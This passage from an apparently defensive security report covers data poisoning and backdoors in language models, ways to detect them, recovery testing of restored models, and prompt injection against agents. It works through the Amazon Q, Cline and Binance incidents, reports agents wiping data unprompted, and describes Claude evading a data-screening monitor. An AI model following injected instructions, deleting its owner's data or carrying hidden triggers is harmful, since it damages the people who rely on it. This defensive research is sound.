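Researchers may object that these security measures slow their work. They test many small changes, and a twenty-minute experiment is much less useful if it has to wait a day for approval. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on training platforms and defences against them, attributes weak security partly to the pressure to release models quickly. This suggests that teams expect security to slow them down, but doesn't show by how much. Neither X-Force study measures the delay.

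The controls probably differ a great deal in how much work they take and how much they slow research. Logging takes storage space and someone to read the alerts, but researchers hardly notice it. Short-lived credentials take work to set up and can interrupt long jobs if renewal fails, but they usually save researchers from handling keys at all. Approving job definitions is the most likely to slow research, because it adds a wait each time someone changes the code.

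A company can reduce that wait by reviewing only the jobs that need sensitive data. Researchers could run any code they like on a small sample with the customers' details removed, under an identity that can't access anything else. They would need approval only to train on the full dataset. This suits the example company, which retrains once a week, but would work less well for a laboratory whose researchers study effects that appear only at full scale, since most of their jobs would need approval.

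The company could also record for a month how long jobs wait for approval and how often staff ask for an exception. Long waits are a security problem too, because researchers may respond by sharing a privileged login or keeping their own copies of the data.

Separating the backups is the easiest control to justify. Researchers don't need to change or delete backups to train a model, so removing that permission from their training jobs should not slow them down.

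## Poisoned datasets and altered models: when restored files still cannot be trusted

Separate backups protect a company's data and models from deletion, but not from changes an attacker made before the backup ran. An attacker can make such changes after breaking in, or can publish a harmful dataset and wait for someone to use it. A harmful dataset can run code on the machine that loads it, or teach a model a behaviour that its owner doesn't know about.

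### Datasets that run code

Most public datasets consist of tables, text or images, which a program only reads. Some publishers also supply a loading script, a short Python program that downloads the files and arranges them for training. Running the script gives its publisher the same access to the machine as loading a malicious pickle model would give an attacker.

Hugging Face's dataset library ran these scripts for years but dropped support for them in version 4, released in 2025. Older versions still run them, and an attacker can persuade people to run a script by hand, as in the fake OpenAI repository. Datasets stored as pickle files are dangerous for the same reason pickle models are.

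The remedy is also the same: a format that holds only data, or conversion to plain tables on an isolated machine. Either one removes the code but leaves any poisoned examples in place.

### How few examples an attacker needs

In data poisoning, an attacker adds or changes training examples so that the model learns something its owner did not intend. The aim is usually to plant a backdoor, often one triggered by a particular word or phrase.

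Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed in documents that each contained the start of an ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 of these documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise, but the attack failed with 100. The largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest but needed no more poisoned documents. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

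The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is closer to what the example company does. The team fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

Most of these backdoors were simple. The team tested the effect of further training on clean data on one of them, and it gradually weakened the backdoor. They did not test whether a backdoor from the first stage of training would survive the safety training that commercial models receive later.

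An outsider would find it harder to poison the example company's data than these numbers suggest. Customers write the enquiries, so an attacker could send hundreds containing a trigger phrase. But the attacker also needs to control the answers, which staff write. Someone who labels data for the company could change the answers, and so could an intruder with the retraining job's storage key.

### Why screening can miss poisoned data

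Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a large amount of clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data instead of diluting it.

In the main experiment, researchers told a language model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 lists it produced contained no German. When the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on these lists alone, it never answered in German. After they added 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users to the training data, the model answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that did not.

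It is odd that lists of numbers can teach a model German, but earlier research had found that a model can pick up unrelated traits from the output of another model with the same starting weights. The dilution effect does not depend on this kind of transfer. Clarke and colleagues also trained a small network to read handwritten digits, after putting a white patch in the corner of some digits and labelling them as 7. They then tested the patch on kinds of digit that they had not poisoned. The network read 9.8% of these as 7, which rose to 60.5% when the team added clean examples to the training data.

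Their explanation is that the trigger and the task always appear together in the poisoned examples, so training can link the German to either the name or the number lists. It tends to link the German to the lists because they are more prominent, and the German then doesn't appear in ordinary conversation, which has no number lists. With clean examples that have number lists but no German, training links the German to the name instead.

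A simple formula captures this. If there are *p* poisoned examples and *n* clean ones of the same kind, the share of the trait that appears after the trigger is:

share = 1 / (1 + *c*/*p* + *c*/(*a* + *n*))

*a* and *c* stand for how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. Clarke and colleagues use 50 for *a* and 1,500 for *c* as an illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples and no clean ones, the share is 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 3%. With 100,000 clean examples added, it is about 76%. These values are close to the measured 0% and 72%, but they only weakly support the explanation because the constants are illustrative. The formula also doesn't explain why one model learned the backdoor from poisoned examples alone when there were enough of them.

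A company that checks a suspicious batch of data by training a test model on that batch alone can miss a backdoor. The test model may behave perfectly even if the real one acquires a backdoor from the full dataset. The effect was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones, as a company's customer enquiries probably would. Staff therefore need to test a model trained on the full dataset.

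The evidence comes from small models and poison that the researchers made themselves. In the German experiment, the attack needed at least about 500 poisoned examples, regardless of how much clean data there was. However, Clarke and colleagues also cite studies in which clean data weakened the poison, so a company can't assume that clean data will or won't help.

Reading the examples for harmful content can fail too. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told Anthropic's model Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misbehave. The data had to pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses to screen its own training data. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play.

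Claude had a large advantage because it could practise against the monitor. Most attackers could not do that with a company's private screening system, but they could with one that anyone can download. Screening is still useful against careless attackers, but it can't show that a dataset is safe.

### Looking for a backdoor in a finished model

If the data may be poisoned, the next option is to examine the model. This is difficult because models with backdoors "behave normally under almost all conditions", according to Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026).

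In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) put backdoors in about 800 versions of six open models and tried to recover the triggers. They assumed the defender has the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but doesn't have the training data or know the trigger.

The most successful method was to try about 24,000 words and word fragments one at a time and rank them by how often they caused the misbehaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. A real defender would probably do worse, since the researchers had put the trigger on the list. The search suits a one-word trigger such as "pls", but no list can cover every phrase. One attack used no trigger word, and the model became negative whenever a particular person came up.

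Three automated searches that did not use a list never found the trigger, but instead found general ways around the models' safety training. Standard ability tests also helped little, because average scores stayed within about 2.5% of those for the same models fine-tuned without poison. Scores on a truthfulness test moved by up to 10%, which a company could notice if it had a clean version for comparison.

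*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built at Microsoft, that looks for backdoors in models without being given the trigger. Models tend to memorise poisoned examples, so the scanner tries to make them repeat those examples. It then checks whether possible triggers cause unusual patterns in the model's output and internal activity. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with a backdoor for writing insecure code. It may miss triggers that vary or depend on context.

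*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a test of the scanner's premise on a model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter. Only one of 512 random outputs had anything to do with the backdoor. The test covered only the scanner's first step, but it suggests that some models' random outputs contain very little evidence of a backdoor.

These tools are worth running on a model from an uncertain source. If they flag the model, that is a good reason to reject it, but passing doesn't prove that it is clean.

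### Has integrity extortion happened?

There is no publicly confirmed case of an attacker secretly altering a model and then demanding payment. The poisoning studies describe laboratory attacks, and none of the intrusions in the earlier sections ended with such a demand. It may still have happened, since a victim might keep it quiet.

Attackers also have practical reasons to prefer encryption or theft to altering a model. A victim can see that its files are encrypted, but an attacker who claims to have altered a model has to prove it, and the obvious way is to reveal the backdoor's trigger. Staff can then try that trigger on older copies of the model until they find one that does not react, which shows roughly when the tampering began. However, an attacker might plant several backdoors and reveal only one, so that older copy may still contain others.

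The company can also check part of the claim. If the file's current hash matches the one recorded when the model was released, nobody has changed the weights since, but the attacker could still have poisoned the training data earlier.

### Testing a restored model's behaviour

In the test that Min and Kwak propose, the company keeps a small set of test inputs, which they call a golden dataset, and records how the healthy model responds to them. After an attack, staff load the restored model in an isolated environment, run the same inputs, and apply this rule:

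1. If the model does not load, block it.
2. If its accuracy is below a set minimum, block it.
3. If its output probabilities differ from the recorded ones by more than a set limit, block it.
4. Otherwise, approve it.

The third step uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. If P(x) is the healthy model's probability for an output x, and Q(x) is the restored model's, then:

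KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

The Σ means adding up the results for every possible output. Suppose a model sorts enquiries into "urgent" and "routine". For one enquiry, the healthy model gave 90% for urgent and 10% for routine, while the restored model gives 60% and 40%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.4), which is 0.365 − 0.139, or about 0.23. Both models would label the enquiry urgent, so an accuracy test would not detect the change.

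Identical probabilities give a divergence of zero. If the restored model gives zero probability to any outcome that had a probability above zero in the healthy model, the divergence is infinite.

### The four experiments

The first experiment used 32 images and ResNet-18, the image-recognition model from HiddenLayer's demonstration. Min and Kwak added random noise to about 30% of the weights, to imitate ransomware that encrypts only parts of a file. The KL divergence became infinite. In a second version, they changed the last layer so that the model favoured one answer, and the divergence was 15.19. Both model files loaded normally, but the rule blocked them.

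In the second experiment, they damaged between 0.1% and 1% of the weights of TinyLlama, a small language model, and tested it with five prompts such as "The capital of France is". They measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. A perplexity of 33 means the model did about as well as someone choosing at random among 33 equally likely words. The healthy model scored 33.04. With 0.1% of its weights damaged, it scored about 7.5 million, and with 0.5%, about 25 million. The limit was twice the healthy score, so the rule blocked both damaged versions.

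In the third experiment, Min and Kwak left the model unchanged. They gave Mistral-7B, a larger language model, 20 requests with and without added text that told it to ignore its rules. The gate (their term for the approval step) measured only how often the model refused requests it should refuse. With the added text, that rate rose from 50% to 87.5%, well above the 40% minimum, so the gate approved the model. But the model also refused every harmless request, all of which it had answered without the added text.

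Min and Kwak acknowledge that a gate needs to measure both safety and usefulness. A service could easily become useless after a real attack, for example if staff restored the wrong version of a safety filter and the service began to reject every request.

In the fourth experiment, they planted a backdoor in a small image classifier. They took car pictures from CIFAR-10, a public collection of small photographs, added a red three-by-three-pixel square in the corner, and labelled them as birds. The trained model classified every test car with the square as a bird. It classified 67.33% of 150 ordinary pictures correctly.

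Here Min and Kwak compared the model with a healthy one using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each model is from the average of the two and is never infinite. For the two-outcome example above, it is about 0.06. The divergence averaged 0.024 on ordinary pictures and 0.627 on pictures with the square. With a limit of 0.0998, they report, the test flagged all the pictures with the square and one of the 150 ordinary ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.67%.

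### What the results are worth

Checking the weights against a trusted hash would have caught the damage in the first two experiments, because changing even one weight changes the hash. The recovery procedure that Min and Kwak use for comparison makes a much weaker check, accepting any file that loads and has an intact structure.

They argue that an attacker might also replace the stored hashes. This is a real risk, but their own method has the same weakness, since they assume that nobody has tampered with the golden dataset, a set of test inputs with recorded answers. A hash is easier to protect than that dataset because it is only a few dozen characters long.

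A behavioural test is more useful where there is no hash to compare. For example, a retrained model's weights will differ from the old model's even if nothing is wrong with it. The test can also reveal faults outside the weights, such as a damaged safety filter or an incompatible library.

The backdoor result is much less convincing. The test detected the backdoor only on pictures that contained the red square, and a real defender would not know to include such pictures in the test set. Without them, the model would have passed, because its average divergence on ordinary pictures was 0.024, far below the limit of 0.0998.

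The backdoored model could not have failed on the ordinary pictures, because Min and Kwak set the limit at the model's own average on those pictures plus three standard deviations, which is always above the average.

The false-alarm rate is also misleading because it is the share of ordinary pictures on which the backdoored model exceeded the limit. A company needs to know how often the test would block a healthy model, especially one it has just retrained. To find out, it would have to train several healthy models and measure how much they differ.

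The test sets are also very small. A damaged model that answers one enquiry in 20 wrongly would answer five randomly chosen questions without a mistake about 77% of the time, 32 questions about 19% of the time, and 150 questions almost never. Min and Kwak suggest using 10 to 50 examples for each type of answer in practice, and estimate that a test costs less than a cent in computing time, so there is little reason to use only five. A bigger set still won't reveal a backdoor unless one of the questions contains the trigger.

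### Changing the weights in memory

Both hashes and behavioural tests can miss tampering on the machine that runs the model. The security company Eclypsium warns that an attacker who controls the operating system, the graphics drivers or the firmware (the software built into hardware) could change the weights after the machine has loaded them (Geller, 2026, *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*). In one of its examples, the model begins to recommend unsafe software libraries.

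The file on disk would stay the same, so its hash would still match, and the model would pass a behavioural test on any other machine. This is a security vendor's warning about what is possible. An extortionist with that much control over a server could encrypt it instead, so the risk is probably low for most companies.

They can reduce it further by reinstalling the affected servers from trusted copies, including the firmware where the manufacturer allows it. They should then run the last behavioural test on the machine that will serve the model.

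### A recovery plan

A company has to prepare for recovery before an attack by keeping backups in storage where no one, not even an administrator, can change or delete a file before a set date. The backup system also needs its own credentials.

Unalterable storage preserves a poisoned file as well as a clean one, so the age of the copies matters. If attackers had been inside a company's systems for two months, as they were in Ireland's health service, and the company kept only its last four weekly copies, all four would date from after the break-in. Keeping some monthly copies for a year would give it much older versions to restore from, and the extra storage is cheap for a company that fine-tunes a small model.

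The company should store its training data and its weights separately, under different credentials. If it loses the weights, it can rebuild them from the data. If somebody has tampered with the data, an older set of weights can keep the service running while staff investigate. Saving each week's new examples as a separate dated batch, instead of updating one large file, also lets staff leave out the batches from a suspicious period without losing the rest.

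Each time the company approves a release, it should record hashes of the weights, data batches, code, filters and test questions. It should keep the list where neither the training machine nor the backup system can change it; a paper copy would do. Each hash needs a date so that staff can tell whether it predates a break-in.

After an attack, staff first compare the restored files with this list, then test the model's behaviour in isolation. The example company could reasonably start with a few hundred questions, including harmless requests, requests the model should refuse, and any trigger the attacker has revealed. If the model passes, it can return to limited service. Min and Kwak suggest blocking its access to outside services and live databases, and not letting it make automatic decisions, until the checks are complete.

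Whether to retrain depends mainly on when the attacker first gained the ability to change the data or the weights.

| What staff find | What to do |
|---|---|
| The weights match a hash from before the break-in | Restore them after a behavioural test |
| The weights do not match, but an older copy matches a hash from before the break-in | Restore the older copy, and retrain only if the lost improvements matter |
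| The attacker could change the examples before the latest training run | Restore the last model from before that time, and retrain without the suspect batches |
| Nobody can tell when the attacker got in | Retrain from the open base model, using examples that staff have checked |
| Nobody can check the examples either | Use the base model without fine-tuning while staff write new examples |
| The hash matches, but the model fails its behavioural test | Check the filters, instructions, libraries and hardware before retraining |

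Suppose the example company discovers on 30 June that an attacker has had its storage key since 9 June, and that the company has trained three models in that time. All three match their hashes, because the company's own pipeline produced the models and recorded the hashes. Any of them could still have a backdoor, since the attacker could edit the training examples. Staff should go back to the last model from before 9 June and retrain without the data batches added since that date. They also need to check the hashes of the older batches, which the attacker could have edited.

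Retraining should start from the base model, even though it would be quicker to train the suspect model a little more on clean data. Souly and colleagues found that such extra training weakened a backdoor only slowly, and Microsoft points to tests at Anthropic in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors. For the example company, starting again is a small job as long as it still has clean examples.

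Retraining from the base model does not remove a backdoor that was already in it. Developers train base models largely on public web pages, which outsiders can edit. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. A company can't check for such tampering itself, so its best protection is to choose a base model from a developer that screens its data and tests for backdoors.

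The company should also practise the whole procedure, perhaps once or twice a year, by rebuilding the model from its backups on a separate machine. This shows whether anything is missing, such as an old library or the settings for the last training run. It also produces another healthy model, which the company needs to compare with the current one to set a sensible limit for its behavioural test.

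## Prompts as a way in: agents whose tools can be turned against their owner

An agent is a language model connected to tools, which it might use to search a mailbox, edit files, run commands or call a cloud service. An agent with clean weights and training data can still harm its owner if its tools act on the owner's systems and it reads text that an attacker wrote.

In prompt injection, an attacker puts text where a model will read it, meaning to make the model follow the attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the text directly into a chat, but indirect prompt injection is a greater threat to companies. In the indirect form, an agent reads the text in an email, a web page or a bug report while working for someone else.

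### Why models confuse instructions with data

A language model receives the developer's rules, the user's request and any document the agent has opened as one sequence of tokens, which are words and fragments of words. Special markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the rules and the request priority over the document. But the markers are also tokens in that sequence, and the training only reduces the chance that a model will follow instructions in a document.

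Programmers largely solved a similar problem in databases by sending the command and the user's data separately, so that the data can't change the command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no such boundary, and that developers may never fully fix prompt injection.

The boundary would also be hard to define. An agent summarising a supplier's email should ignore any instructions in it, but an agent told to "deal with the requests in this email" has to follow some of them. The model has to judge, partly from text the attacker wrote, which instructions the user would want it to follow.

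### From an outside document to the company's storage

A model only produces text, so prompt injection does not encrypt data by itself. The software around the model runs a tool when that text contains a request for one. The model in Min and Kwak's test had no tools, so the injected text could only make its answers worse.

Suppose a company has an agent that files invoices. It opens email attachments, reads the amounts and saves the files in cloud storage. An attacker sends an invoice with hidden text telling the agent to empty the storage. Whether that works depends on several permissions:

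1. The agent can open attachments from strangers. If it accepted only known suppliers, the attacker would first have to take over a supplier's email account.
2. The agent has a tool that can delete or overwrite files. If its only storage tool saves new files, the model may ask for a deletion, but the software has no way to carry it out. A general command-line tool removes this protection.
3. The agent's credential allows deletion in the folders that matter. The storage service checks the credential and knows nothing about the reason for the request. A key that opens only the invoice folder therefore protects the model weights even if the injection succeeds completely.
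4. The credential also allows the agent to delete old versions and backups. Without that permission, staff can restore the files.

To extort money, the attacker would also have to copy or encrypt the files. Copying them would require an agent that can send files out of the company, and encrypting them would require one that can run code or rewrite files. An agent with a command line and open internet access can do all of this, but the invoice agent doesn't need either to do its job.

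### The instructions planted in Amazon Q

In July 2025, a hacker planted instructions in Amazon Q, an assistant that programmers use inside the code editor VS Code. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the project's build system held a GitHub token with too much access. The hacker used the token to add code to the public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

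The planted instructions were for the assistant to delete the user's local files. They also listed cloud resources to remove, including storage, rented servers and user accounts, according to AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the altered version passed Amazon's verification and was available for two days.

A syntax error stopped the code from running, and AWS found no changes to customers' systems. 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* first reported the hacker's claim to have wanted to expose Amazon's "security theater". According to SC Media, the hacker also claimed to have made the wiper defective on purpose, as a warning. The syntax error could have been deliberate or an ordinary mistake, so the incident was either a demonstration or a failed attempt at destruction.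 It was not ransomware, since the instructions called for deletion and the hacker is not known to have demanded money.

The hacker got in much as the LiteLLM attackers did, through a powerful credential in a build pipeline. But the hacker did not need to write a program to find each developer's files and servers, because the assistant could look for them using the developer's cloud login. A developer whose login could only read cloud resources would have lost local files at most.

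### A bug report that may have cost Cline its publishing key

In the Amazon case, the instructions came inside the software, but the attack on Cline, an open-source coding agent, probably began with text from a stranger. Cline's developers used an agent running Anthropic's model Claude to sort bug reports on GitHub. Any GitHub user could start this agent by opening a report, and it had permission to run commands and edit files, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*.

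The security researcher Adnan Khan found that the title of a report could contain instructions to install an attacker's software. The agent that sorted the reports did not have the keys for publishing Cline, but it shared a cache, a store of files that speeds up repeated jobs, with the nightly publishing job, which did. An attacker's code in the sorting job could leave altered files in the cache for the publishing job to use.

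On 17 February 2026, someone used a stolen key to publish Cline 2.3.0 on npm, the main index of JavaScript packages. The only change was a script that installed OpenClaw, an unrelated AI agent that is not malicious, according to OSV. The release was available for about eight hours. The figure in the title of *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) is an approximate count of downloads, which may not equal the number of machines.

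Prompt injection probably led to the theft of the key. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* identifies a bug report whose title was copied from Khan's public demonstration. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says the attacker "reportedly" used this route, but SafeDep notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the theft happened.

The attacker stole a credential and used it to publish an unauthorised release of Cline, for unknown reasons. The attacker encrypted nothing and made no known demand for payment. Still, this case comes closest to showing how prompt injection could lead to ransomware, because the same credential could have been used to send a credential stealer like the one in LiteLLM to everyone who updated Cline that morning.

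### The AI tool in the Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, attackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, using one of the company's own AI tools in the attack. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies responsibility.

The theft began in June, according to the Futurism article *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026). An engineer on the team that manages Binance's wallets wanted to install an AI coding tool. He clicked a malicious advertisement and got a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program that developers use to install other software. Binance noticed, replaced his computer and changed his credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. The "vibe coding" in the headline (writing software by telling an AI what to build) refers to this infection.

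In September, the attackers used a fake job interview to persuade a second engineer to download a coding assignment containing malware. According to *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist* (Muncaster, 2026), on 20 October they used his computer to get into an internal AI tool, and through the tool they compromised two colleagues' computers. One of these computers held a token for deploying containers, which the attackers used nine days later to run a malicious script against the service that approves transfers from Binance's wallets.

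The AI tool therefore helped the attackers move from one computer to two others. Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, writes that they used it "to take control of the exchange's wallets", but this omits the stolen token and the nine days in between. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, gives a more accurate account in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*. He considers the use of the victim's own AI the only new element, and says of the other steps that "None of it required a model". Using the AI still mattered because it led the attackers to the computer with the token, though they might have found another way there.

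There is no public evidence of prompt injection in this attack. Binance lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, but the published accounts don't explain what the tool was or how the attackers misused it. They already controlled an engineer's computer, so they may have logged in as him and given the tool orders directly, with no need to hide instructions in a document. Binance later rebuilt the tool's access controls, which suggests the tool or its users had too much access.

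This was theft, with no reported encryption or ransom demand. But ransomware groups also need to move between computers, and a tool that can act on colleagues' machines would help them just as much. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for prompt injection.

### How well the defences work

A company can filter out injected text before the agent reads it, or choose a model trained to ignore it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested both kinds of defence, using attacks adapted to each defence. Anthropic also published results for Claude for Chrome, an agent that operates a web browser, and Claude Opus 4.5, a model released in November 2025.

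Another option is to assume that some injections will succeed and limit what the agent can do. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that takes this approach, and tests it on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks.

| Defence | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 12 published defences, including filters and trained models | Nasr and colleagues' adapted attacks, October 2025 | Success rate above 90% against most of them |
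| Safeguards in Claude for Chrome | Anthropic's 123 attack cases, August 2025 | 11.2% of attacks succeeded, against 23.6% without the safeguards |
| Training in Claude Opus 4.5 | Attacks from the security company Gray Swan, November 2025 | 4.7% succeeded within one attempt, 33.6% within 10 and 63.0% within 100 |
| Limits on actions in CaMeL | AgentDojo, 2025 | The agent completed 77% of tasks with a security guarantee, against 84% for an agent without the defence |

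For most of the 12 defences, developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They had mainly tested fixed sets of known attacks, whereas a real attacker can keep rewriting the text until it gets through. A filter is cheap, though, and may still stop attackers who copy a published example, as the attacker in the Cline case seems to have done.

The low success rate per attempt against Opus 4.5 is only partly reassuring, because an attacker can easily send a hundred emails. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of 100 attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The measured figure was lower, at 63%, so the model must have resisted some kinds of attack very consistently.

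The result also depends heavily on the test. In the same month, Anthropic reported that about 1% of attacks succeeded against Opus 4.5 in a browser with newer safeguards, even when the attacker could adapt. These models are now a year old, and current ones may do better. But Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reported in July that four research teams had broken AI agents, including Claude for Chrome, in ten days.

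CaMeL limits what an attack can do, whether or not a model recognises it. One model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program. A second model reads the outside text, but it has no tools and can only supply values for the plan, such as the amount on an invoice. The software tracks where each value came from and checks it against the company's rules before running a tool. Hidden text in an invoice could still make the agent record the wrong amount, but it could not add a deletion to the plan.

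The guarantee depends on how good the rules are, and someone has to write them. The drop from 84% to 77% is a loss of about one in twelve of the tasks the ordinary agent could complete. The loss would probably be greater when the agent has to decide what to do from what it reads, as when it fixes a problem described in a bug report.

### How much freedom an agent needs

Permission limits are easier to justify because they also protect against an agent's own mistakes. In April, Mallett (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the coding agent Cursor had wiped a company's database in nine seconds. Another agent reportedly erased a finished television season from a production server (Tom's Hardware, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*). *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases of damage without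 an attacker, but the failure rate is unknown because nobody knows how many agents worked without trouble. An attacker who took control of these agents could have done the same damage on purpose.

The objection is that companies use agents because they can act. A coding agent that can't run commands can't test its own work, and an agent that needs a new permission for every task saves little time.

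Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) recommends that an unsupervised agent have no more than two of three things: input from untrusted sources, access to sensitive systems or data, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Cline's sorting agent had all three in effect, because the shared cache connected it to the publishing keys. It could have sorted bug reports with permission only to read and label them. A separate agent, working on requests from staff, could have edited the code.

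The same approach works for office agents. In the Korean-language column *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* (2026), the lawyer Lee Kwang-wook recommends separating permission to view from permission to change, and permission to draft from permission to send. He also advises companies to enforce these limits in the system itself, because a model may not follow a written instruction to ignore outsiders.

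Keeping old file versions that the agent can't delete, as a company would for a training job, reduces the agent's usefulness even less. Few tasks require permanent deletion, and the agent can still reorganise and edit files. An agent that reads private files also needs limits on where it can send data, similar to those for a training job.

### Why people stop reading approval requests

A company could give an agent broad permissions and have a person approve every action. This works reasonably well when requests are rare. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission requests. Most requests are harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless, but it helps explain why their attention fades.

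If an employee receives 200 requests a day and one in 10,000 is malicious, they would see a malicious request about once every 50 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones. They might not notice it, because developers install software all the time and a request to install another package, as in the Cline attack, looks like normal work.

Agents may take some actions without asking the employee to approve them. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes injection flaws that let certain commands run without confirmation if the user had opened a malicious file in a chat session. In some cases, invisible characters could disguise the commands. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a different flaw that did not involve injection. Once a user agreed to trust a project folder, commands in its settings could run automatically.

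Tighter limits can make approval more effective by reducing the number of requests. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that running Claude Code in a sandbox that restricted its access to files and the network cut permission requests by 84% in internal use. Staff can then focus on the few actions that could do lasting harm, such as deleting backups, changing permissions or sending files to a new address.

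The approval screen should show the exact action and the files it affects, taken from the software rather than the model's explanation. The text planted in Amazon Q described its deletions as cleaning up the system, and a model that had followed it might have described them to the user the same way.

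## Mapping what an attacker can reach: a worked example

Limiting an agent's permissions does little good if a notebook or build machine in the same company stores a key to everything the agent can't access. A company can find such keys by mapping its AI system.

### Drawing the map

1. List the components. An AI bill of materials is a good start. It is an inventory of the models, datasets, libraries and services in an AI system, with their origins and versions. Add the machines, accounts and backups, which these inventories usually omit.
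2. Mark everything that outsiders can influence, such as servers open to the internet, packages and models from public sites, and documents that strangers send.
3. Draw an arrow wherever control of one component gives an attacker control of the next, or access to what it holds.
4. Label the arrow "network", "code" or "credential", depending on how the attacker would get across. For a credential, also note whether it can read, change or delete files.
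5. Start at each marked component and follow the arrows to the models, the data and the backups. Write down every complete path.
6. Test any arrow that staff are unsure about.

The labels matter because each kind of arrow needs a different fix. A firewall rule can remove a network arrow but may not affect a credential arrow. The permissions show which paths allow only theft and which also allow encryption.

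A company without time for the whole map can work backwards from its backups. It can list every account that can delete the backups, then every machine that holds a password or key for one of those accounts. This finds the most damaging arrows first.

### The example company's map

Suppose the company with the fine-tuned model has expanded its AI system. It now has four components that take something from outside:

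- An orchestration tool, similar to Langflow, connects the model to other services. It is open to the internet so that staff can use it from home. It also saves new customer enquiries for the weekly retraining.
- A build runner, a machine that tests and packages the company's code, installs the newest libraries from the public package index.
- A data scientist uses a research notebook to try out models from a public hub, some of them pickle files.
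- An assistant agent reads documents from customers and suppliers and helps staff answer them. Its login can only read the company's search index.

The tool, the runner and the notebook all hold the retraining job's cloud storage key (the training key), which an engineer reused because it already worked. The key can read, change and delete the models and the training data, and it can still do the same to the backups because the job used to make its own.

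| Path | Outside source | How the attacker gets in | Component | What its credential allows | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Internet | Network | Orchestration tool | Read, change, delete | Models and data |
| 2 | Internet | Network | Orchestration tool | Read, change, delete | Backups |
| 3 | Package index | Code | Build runner | Read, change, delete | Models and data |
| 4 | Package index | Code | Build runner | Read, change, delete | Backups |
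| 5 | Model hub | Code | Research notebook | Read, change, delete | Models and data |
| 6 | Model hub | Code | Research notebook | Read, change, delete | Backups |
| 7 | Outside documents | Code | Assistant agent | Read only | Search index |

The label on path 7 is slightly imprecise, since a supplier's letter is not a program. But if a prompt injection succeeds, the text in the letter determines what the agent does, much as code would.

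Three of the four entry points lead to both the models and the backups. An attacker who took over the tool, the runner or the notebook could encrypt the weights and the training examples, then delete the backups the company would need to recover from the attack.

The agent gives an attacker the least here, though it is probably the component that worries managers most. It can't change or delete anything, but it could expose confidential passages from the search index if it can send text out of the company, for example by replying to suppliers. Path 7 could therefore lead to extortion over stolen data, but not to encryption.

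### Closing an entry point or splitting the key

The company could secure one of the entry points or change what the training key can access. The table assumes each change works perfectly, which overstates the benefits of pinning and isolated conversion in particular.

| Change | Paths cut, out of the six that use the training key |
|---|---|
| Take the orchestration tool off the internet | Two (1 and 2) |
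| Pin the build runner's packages | Two (3 and 4) |
| Convert downloaded models on an isolated machine | Two (5 and 6) |
| Stop the training key from opening the backups | Three (2, 4 and 6) |
| Give each component its own key, with only the permissions it needs | All six |

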